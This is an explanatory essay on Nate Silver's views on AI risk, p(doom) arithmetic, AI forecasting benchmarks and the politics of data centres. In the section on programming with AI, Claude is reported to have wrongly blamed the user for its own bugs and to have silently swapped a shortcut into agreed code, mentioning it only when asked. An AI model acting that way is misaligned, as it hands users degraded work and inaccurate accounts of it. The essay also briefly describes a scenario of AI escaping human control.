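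Each step up the scale means ten times the impact and about a tenth of the frequency. Silver expects a 7 about once a decade, an 8 once a century and a 9 once a millennium. Nuclear weapons are a 9 because of their expected value. They haven't changed most people's daily lives, but they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s on his scale and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this absurd, and respondents to a poll he ran overwhelmingly agreed. But he finds the top of the scale very useful. Sceptics think AI will reach 8 at most this century, which would make it as important as the internet, while worriers expect something like a 10. McCluskey says almost nobody expects it to end up between 8.5 and 9.5.

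Silver also charts how good or bad the results might be at each level. At level 10, he gives 50/50 odds that they are very good or very bad. If we treat "very bad" as doom and ignore the danger at lower levels, a p(doom) of 2 to 20 percent implies a 4 to 40 percent chance that AI reaches level 10. Someone who accepts Silver's odds and is sure that AI will reach level 10 should have a p(doom) of about 50 percent.

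Mowshowitz thinks the chart is too gloomy about level 8 and too hopeful about level 10. He expects competition to force people and companies to hand more and more decisions to ever more ruthless AIs, even if engineers learn to make each AI do what its owner wants. He also complains that most serious arguments for optimism are arguments that AI won't reach level 10. He wishes people who believe this would say so, and say whether they'd be worried if it did.

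### Altman's bet

Silver interviewed Altman in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Altman knew how well OpenAI's next models were doing but wasn't yet famous, and Silver found him a little less guarded than he later became. Altman said misaligned AI, AI whose goals differ from what people want, could be catastrophic for civilisation. But he expected AI to end global poverty and lengthen human lives, and thought this made the risk worth taking. He told Silver that some pessimists were pessimistic "because it makes them cool".

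This is an expected value argument much like Bankman-Fried's, and Wiblin asked how different Altman is from Bankman-Fried. Silver doesn't think Altman would take Bankman-Fried's 50/50 bet on the world, though one of Silver's sources thought Altman might take it at 90/10. Altman has said he values his friends and family far above strangers, which Silver found reassuring because it shows Altman isn't a strict utilitarian.

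Wiblin thought there were more important differences. Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe, so they had no chance to stop him. Altman has said publicly that AI could kill us all, so anyone who dislikes the gamble can try to regulate OpenAI. FTX's depositors also had nothing to gain from Bankman-Fried's bets, whereas nearly everyone would benefit if AI went well, even if Altman got far more than his share.

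Silver agreed that Altman is candid. He doesn't share the common suspicion that Altman's warnings are a form of advertising, since he thinks people in this world mostly say what they believe. But when Carroll suggested on Mindscape that Altman is rushing because he thinks he can control AI better than his rivals can, Silver said this could be a self-serving rationale. He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If every company believes that Google or China will build the technology anyway, each has a reason to hurry, even if it would prefer everyone to slow down.

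### When is the gamble worth taking?

Suppose p is the probability of doom, L is the loss from doom, and G is the gain from success. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)G − pL, so the gamble breaks even when G = pL/(1 − p). If p is 2 percent, the gain has to be at least L/49. If p is 20 percent, it has to be at least L/4, about twelve times as much. If L is the value of the world as it is now, AI has to make the world about 2 percent better in the first case and 25 percent better in the second.

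If you think the gain would be larger than L/4, the bet looks good anywhere in Silver's range. If you think it would be L/10, the bet is very good at 2 percent but very bad at 20 percent. It breaks even at 1/11, or about 9 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent that Silver calls the consensus.

L also depends on the definition of doom. A p(doom) of 20 percent may include futures in which people survive without power, which are presumably less bad than extinction. If the average loss at 20 percent were half as large, the gain needed would fall from L/4 to L/8.

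Another problem is that the calculation compares going ahead only with never going ahead, but people could also wait. Wiblin asked how long a delay we should accept to reduce the risk from 20 percent to 15. Suppose G equals L. Going ahead now is worth 0.8L − 0.2L = 0.6L, which is a good bet. At 15 percent risk it is worth 0.7L, so waiting is better if the delay itself reduces that value by less than 0.1L. Altman's argument could therefore support building AI eventually but not now.

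The sum also gives no special weight to ruin. A 90/10 bet on civilisation seems to break Silver's own rule of keeping the risk of ruin very low. If each new generation of AI were another such bet, the chance of surviving seven of them would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Silver interviewed Victor Vescovo, a mountaineer who nearly died on Aconcagua in Argentina. Vescovo reckons there is always about a 2 percent chance of something like that, but he had chosen to risk his own life.

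Silver worries about consent. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists thought there was a small chance that it would set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. Silver puts that chance at about 1 in 1,000 and asks what right they had to take it. He answers that the war justified the risk and that a government has at least some consent from its people. A private company has much less, and even the low end of Silver's p(doom) range is 20 times the risk he gives for the bomb test.

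### Is it selfish to slow AI down?

Silver nevertheless writes in the book that he wouldn't permanently halt AI if he could, because civilisation has to learn to live with what it builds. He told 80,000 Hours that short pauses might be reasonable, but that it would be selfish for people with good lives in rich countries to block AI for decades. He might accept a world focused on preserving what it had if everyone lived as well as Norwegians do, but most people don't. He also notes that world economic growth peaked around the 1970s and that birth rates are falling.

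Wiblin liked the argument because it reverses the usual complaint that AI is a project for enriching Silicon Valley. Someone struggling in poverty has much more to gain from AI than someone already comfortable. But he pointed out that poor countries have almost no say in how much risk the world takes. American voters, some Chinese officials and perhaps a few British voters can influence that decision, while Nigerians who want to go faster or slower cannot.

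Silver had no real solution. He mentioned an idea from Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, to choose ordinary citizens at random to deliberate, like a jury. He also said his argument depends on having another chance to stop AI in ten years, which is a big assumption. If AI reaches level 10 and goes badly, there won't be another chance, so the people who refuse to stop now have to be confident they'll see the danger in time.

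The argument also depends on the gains reaching the poor, and Silver himself fears that they won't. He describes a future of "hyper-commodified casino capitalism", in which companies use AI to work out the most each customer will pay for a flight and then charge that amount. People who understand what the algorithms are doing might prosper, but everyone else would be exploited. So the accusation of selfishness works well against a permanent ban, but not against a delay that makes AI safer or spreads the benefits more widely.

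### Does p(doom) mean anything?

This arithmetic is pointless if nobody can estimate p, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do so well enough for governments to act on. Insurers can estimate your chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the tournament forecasters' written reasons that made the forecasters' hunches better than anyone else's.

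A good track record doesn't do much to support a forecast of AI risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor say we wouldn't believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections. They also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the other would score better. Silver is right that one upset can discredit a forecaster who gave it a 0.1 percent chance, but almost nothing will expose one who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million. People who join the AI safety community may also be inclined to guess high.

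Carroll made a similar objection directly to Silver. He said that such estimates are "crazy big numbers" extrapolated from tiny amounts of data, and that his own was one in a thousand or less. Silver replied that he might lower his range a little, but that serious people had thought about the question for longer than he had and he ought to defer to them somewhat. Earlier in the conversation, Silver had said that his concern is making decisions under practical uncertainty. He told Wiblin that when data is thin, you should try every reasonable version of a model, and if two of them give radically different answers, you have to find some way of averaging them.

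Averaging the ends of Silver's range doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on which average we use. The ordinary average of 2 and 20 percent is 11 percent, while the geometric average, which suits quantities that differ by multiples, is about 6 percent. In the example where success gains a tenth of L, the bet is worth taking at 6 percent but not at 11. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that no government could defend a costly policy with such a number. But a government that does nothing is also gambling, and it can't avoid having some view of how likely disaster is. Silver's range is good enough to show that the danger deserves attention and money, but not to show whether Altman's bet is a good one.

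Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says the term P(doom) became mainstream after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

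Harford describes a project by Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters and helped organise the 2022 tournament. In it, AI forecasters predict smaller disasters as well, starting with AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. We can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and they may tell us something about the larger risks. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. The project uses the same method as asteroid forecasts but has no physics to rely on, so it will work only if small AI disasters turn out to be related to large ones in some regular way.

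Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He tells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped them. Silver's scale is less open to this criticism than his estimate of 2 to 20 percent, because anyone who uses the scale has to say what kind of future they expect before giving the odds.

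## Silver's writing and forecasts on AI, 2025–2026

In "It's time to come to grips with AI", posted on 27 January 2025, Silver told the American left to take AI seriously and criticised people on the left who dismissed language models as mere chatbots. He wrote that even if progress disappointed, AI would rate a high 7 or low 8 on his Technological Richter Scale, somewhere between social media and the internet. In *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* that December, Silver (2025) said this claim concerned the 10th percentile of reasonable expectations, meaning a future in which AI does worse than in about 90% of those a sensible person would consider. He also thought the left was missing an opportunity, because its usual arguments about oligarchy fit an industry of hugely powerful companies.

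That argument sets a minimum for AI's importance and has little to do with how fast AI will advance. Silver came to expect slower progress as the year went on. In March, he used language models to help build his college basketball forecast and was "feeling the AGI", Silicon Valley slang for a sense that AI as capable as people is close. In May he published "ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker". His frustration with its play led him to discount an extremely fast takeoff, in which AI races from roughly human ability to far beyond it. By December his timelines had lengthened slightly, and he thought the January post might read as a little too confident.

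Silver concedes that poker is uniquely hard for language models, and that people should be careful about extrapolating from their own experience. Part of the difficulty may be that a good poker player has to be unpredictable, while a programmer can solve the same problem the same way every time. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies*, recorded in July 2025, he said he sometimes looks at the tournament clock and bluffs if it shows a high number. When you bet an amount equal to the pot, your opponent must pay one unit for a chance to win two, so calling breaks even if exactly a third of your bets are bluffs. If you bluff much more or less often than that, an observant opponent can take advantage.

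Silver concluded that AI would be "spiky" for a while, very good at some things and poor at others, which he says became the conventional wisdom during 2025. But this undermines his argument from poker. If a model's abilities are that uneven, its poker blunders are weak evidence of how soon it will be good at programming or AI research, the skills that mainly determine the speed of a takeoff.

### The superforecaster prediction

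Silver's most testable forecast about AI concerns his own trade, forecasting. In July 2024 Tyler Cowen asked him how long it would take AI to match human superforecasters. Silver said at least 10 to 15 years, and Cowen said two or three. When they spoke again a year later, Silver thought his answer was still "probably about right", and put AI's progress since then at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. Cowen now said one to two years, and pointed out that this was the same prediction as before. That put his date between mid-2026 and mid-2027, compared with 2034 at the earliest for Silver.

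By mid-2026 there were results to compare with both forecasts, and Scott Alexander collected them in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a scaffold, a program that leads it through a long research process. Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance. A system from a rival, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check the answer until 2040.

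The Metaculus Cup is a better test. Once a season, Metaculus, a forecasting website, has leading humans and AIs compete on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 tournament, humans came first and second and Preseen's bot came third. Alexander calls this a statistical dead heat, because luck matters so much in any one contest. The early standings of the summer cup support him. Two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen's bot had dropped to 40th.

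Metaculus also tracks models without scaffolds. In May these were approaching the combined forecast of all the site's users but were still well short of its professional forecasters. Metaculus had separately estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander extended the trend to July, added nine months, and got a score of about 31 for the best AIs, against 36 for the professionals. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, the AIs would catch up in about six months. This projection relies on a scaffold estimate that was about nine months old, although several people in the field told him it understated what scaffolds can do.

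Silver's forecast fails even on generous assumptions. If progress had slowed in July 2026 to a tenth of its recent rate, or 0.09 points a month, the AIs would close a five-point gap in 56 months and draw level in early 2031. For the professionals to stay ahead until mid-2034, progress would have to slow to about a seventeenth of its recent rate. Judged by the cup results, the best AIs had already caught up, two years after Silver said they would need at least ten.

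One bad forecast doesn't discredit a forecaster, but by Silver's own reasoning about the 2016 election, it should count somewhat against him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his view implied a 5 percent chance of AI catching up within three years and Cowen's implied 50 percent. The result would then be ten times as likely under Cowen's view as under Silver's. Silver is also wary of specialists with a stake in the answer, and he was one here, because the question was when a machine would be as good as he is. His stake may not have affected his answer, but he would probably raise the possibility if the forecaster were someone else.

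The tests mostly use clear questions that can be settled fairly soon, so they provide much less evidence about how well the bots forecast strange or distant events. Alexander asked the bots about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by verifying what data centres do. FutureSearch gave it a 1 percent chance and Preseen 2.2 percent. Alexander, whose own movement is putting a lot of money into such a treaty, decided the question was not one the bots are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people refusing to trust them.

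AI can match the best human forecasters without beating them. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of p(doom), predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events like elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. That prediction has held so far. Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup, but a 95 percent chance of winning one before 2030. Preseen's bot, however, has already beaten every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on finance.

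Large betting profits are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A bot can do that without having better judgement than a superforecaster, because it can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a person would need hours to find. The founder doesn't expect to repeat this, because his AI has taken most of the easy money and similar AIs now compete for the rest. Silver would expect the same to happen to any edge that large.

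### The political backlash

Silver has done better on politics. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, an August conversation with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Silver (2026) recalls that his reporting trips for the book made him think the politics of AI would be complicated. People in Silicon Valley were saying that AI would take everybody's white-collar jobs, and that it had a 10 percent chance of destroying the world but the upside was high. He doubted a wider audience would welcome this message. AI's possible effects on elections also came up in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, an interview from around the time the book's paperback came out with a new foreword.

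In early 2026 he developed the argument in an essay, "The singularity won't be gentle". The singularity is the point at which AI improves so quickly that ordinary life changes beyond recognition, and Silver expected a political backlash long before then. Public optimism was already low. Fortune (2026) reported in February that only about 59 percent of Americans gave high ratings to the life they expected to have in five years, the lowest figure since Gallup started asking almost 20 years earlier. The question wasn't about AI, but people who expect their lives to get worse have little reason to welcome other people taking a huge gamble.

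Silver makes the same complaint about AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. He spoke to its authors and thinks they badly underrate politics. He says politics can't carry on as normal during a change on that scale. He doesn't know whether the change would bring real revolutions, as the Industrial Revolution coincided with the American and French ones, or whether the scenario is politically impossible, in which case something in the forecast must be wrong. He does credit the authors for assuming that their fictional version of OpenAI becomes very unpopular.

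These possibilities call for very different responses. If politics will slow AI down, people worried about safety may have more time than AI 2027 suggests. If it won't, they face a revolution on the same timetable. The fight over data centres, the buildings that house the chips AI runs on, offers some early evidence. About 70 percent of Americans oppose building them in their own communities. Google searches for "data center" in 2026 were running at about 3.5 times the 2025 level and almost 10 times the 2024 level.

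Sun spent ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan talking to residents, unions and politicians. She expected people to be angry about jobs or suspicious of the AI companies, but many were more furious with their local governments. Developers had made towns compete for projects, while non-disclosure agreements stopped officials from talking to one another or answering rumours. In Saline, Michigan, a township of fewer than 3,000 people, the board voted 4–1 against a data centre, but the township accepted it after the developer sued. Hardly anyone brought up the technology unless Sun asked. People typically thought ChatGPT was fine and sometimes not very useful.

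The backlash arrived, but largely for a different reason from the ones Silver had in mind. He answers that people often have reasonable anxieties that come out in "arguably 'irrational' ways". Sun's example would be the worry about data centres' water use, which she thinks is overblown. She found that a golf course next to one proposed site would use a comparable amount without anybody complaining. Silver's explanation is plausible, but it could be applied to almost any complaint. Anger about a secret deal between a mayor and a developer might have little to do with AI, and a fairer deal might fix it.

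The opposition may also be too weak to stop much. Sun says most voters don't rank data centres among their top five issues unless somebody is building one nearby. Silver trusts issue polls even less than election polls, because they can't be checked against a result. People who answer polls tend to be better informed than the public, and on a new subject they may give whatever answer sounds smart, which he compares to what a language model does. He thinks feeling about AI is only weakly negative and still forming.

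People in the industry likewise told Sun that the protests were annoying but wouldn't stop them. A moratorium usually applies to new data centres, which take about four years to come online, so it can't affect a takeoff that arrives sooner. Companies can also build in Canada or Australia. But a partial pause in Texas did unsettle the people she spoke to, who had assumed they could always build there. Sun thinks a shortage of computing power would mostly lead companies to charge ordinary users more or keep their best models to themselves. If she is right, a successful campaign against data centres could reduce public access to AI without making the most powerful systems less dangerous.

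Silver expects scepticism about AI to fit more naturally on the left. Sun agrees but has noticed that it divides the Democratic coalition. Construction unions love data centres. Workers can get $100 a day in untaxed expenses on top of good wages, and rival sites poach them from one another. Francesca Hong was the only Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin to support a moratorium, and Sun had heard that the others didn't want to upset the building trades.

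Silver's tone in the same conversation had changed considerably from the book, where he treated the bet on AI as a hard problem in expected value. Sun described people in the industry who put the chance that everyone dies at 20 percent and the chance that everyone lives forever at 50 percent, and would happily take that bet. She objected that they were taking it on behalf of people who had no choice. Silver considered a "90-10 gamble" between utopia and the destruction of everything valuable, and said he didn't even want the utopia. He said he likes the world as it is now, in which ChatGPT can find a fault in his model at two in the morning so that he gets to bed sooner.

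That position isn't easy for him to defend, because he is a successful Manhattan writer who is content with things as they are, and in 2024 he called such people selfish for wanting to block AI for decades. But he wasn't calling for a ban, and refusing a 10 percent chance of losing everything is consistent with his old rule about ruin. His remark also exposes a weakness in the industry's calculations, which assume that everyone values the utopia as highly as the people building it do.

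### Programming with AI

By August 2026 Silver had spent about 700 hours since March working on his models, with Claude and ChatGPT as programming assistants. He estimated that AI made the work perhaps 30 percent faster, and he used the time saved to build better models or more of them. He also had AI check his newsletter's copy and facts, which he thinks removes 70 or 80 percent of the errors. But he noted that the modelling had still taken 700 hours of his own work, which showed that AI was well short of doing such projects by itself.

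Silver had particular trouble with Claude. When there was a bug, he says, Anthropic's Opus models always blamed him, though the fault was theirs about 80 percent of the time. They also took shortcuts. PELE, his World Cup model, calculates the probability of every possible score in a match, such as 3–0 to Brazil, and repeats this for 104 matches in each of 100,000 simulated tournaments. Silver and Claude had written precise code for this and applied it to past games, but he then found that Claude had used a shortcut for future ones. He caught it well before publication. When asked about such mismatches, Claude replied that it had assumed the matter wasn't important to him.

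Silver eventually asked OpenAI's Sol to check the code for his midterm election model. It made ten suggestions that Claude hadn't, eight or nine of them useful, and he used Sol for the rest of the project. He suspects that Anthropic's models were saving computing power. Sun wondered whether the cause was the character Anthropic designs into Claude, which includes preferences of its own. Silver caught the simplification because he knew in detail how the calculation should work. A user who had asked Claude for a World Cup forecast without understanding the method probably wouldn't have noticed it.

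### "AI is moving way too fast"

Silver's essay of 24 November 2026, "AI is moving way too fast", starts from his own experience with programming assistants. Info Data's *Perché a Nate Silver l'AI sembra già troppo veloce* (2026), a summary on the website of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that they were only occasionally useful to him in September 2025, but that fourteen months later some tasks that used to take three days took three hours. Between March and September, his newsroom of four people launched a World Cup forecasting model and substantially upgraded its models for college basketball, the midterms and American football. Silver says they could not have done part of this work without Claude and ChatGPT.

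Cutting three working days to three hours is roughly an eightfold gain, far more than the 30 percent Silver gave in August. The tools may have improved in between, but both figures could also be right. If a quarter of a project goes eight times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project takes 0.75 + 0.25/8, or about 78 percent, of the original time, which makes it 28 percent faster. Silver's numbers come from his own experience rather than a controlled test, and the same person might well report either figure, depending on whether he was thinking of a task or a whole model.

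Info Data points out that faster programming also brings a risk of overfitting. When testing an idea takes minutes, a modeller can try far more versions against past results, and one may fit well by luck. If each useless change has a 1-in-20 chance of seeming to improve the model, the chance that at least one of 20 such changes will seem to is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 changes, it is over 99 percent. The resulting model fits old elections very well but does worse on the next one. Avoiding this still depends on the modeller's judgement.

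Silver calls the programming tools miraculous and wonders why he feels so unsettled. For now, they make an expert's judgement more valuable, because a small team that knows its data can attempt much bigger projects. That may not last if models also learn which questions are worth asking. He had seen early signs of this by August, when Sol would correctly run a series of statistical analyses on its own from a short prompt. A newsroom can change how it works between sports seasons, but the tools keep changing while governments deliberate over how to regulate them.

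Silver is much angrier in the other half of the essay. In the passage that Silver (2026) shared on Substack that day, he calls the situation "increasingly unhinged". It seems insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs are racing toward recursive superintelligence, AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, with no confident plan to control it, let alone align it with broader human interests.

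Silver's experience with programming is a good reason to think AI is moving quickly, and he is credible because he had spent 2025 becoming less impressed with it. But his experience is little evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Claude's shortcuts are more relevant to that question, because the model did something other than what Silver wanted and didn't mention it until he asked. That is still far from resisting control, and Silver could fix the problem by switching to a competitor.

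Speed does matter to his older case against stopping AI, though, which assumed there would be a second chance to stop it in ten years. When a technology develops slowly, it can be reasonable to go ahead without a complete plan for controlling it, because there is time to make one. If the labs are as close to recursive superintelligence as he now fears, that chance may never come, and his alarm makes sense even if his p(doom) hasn't changed.
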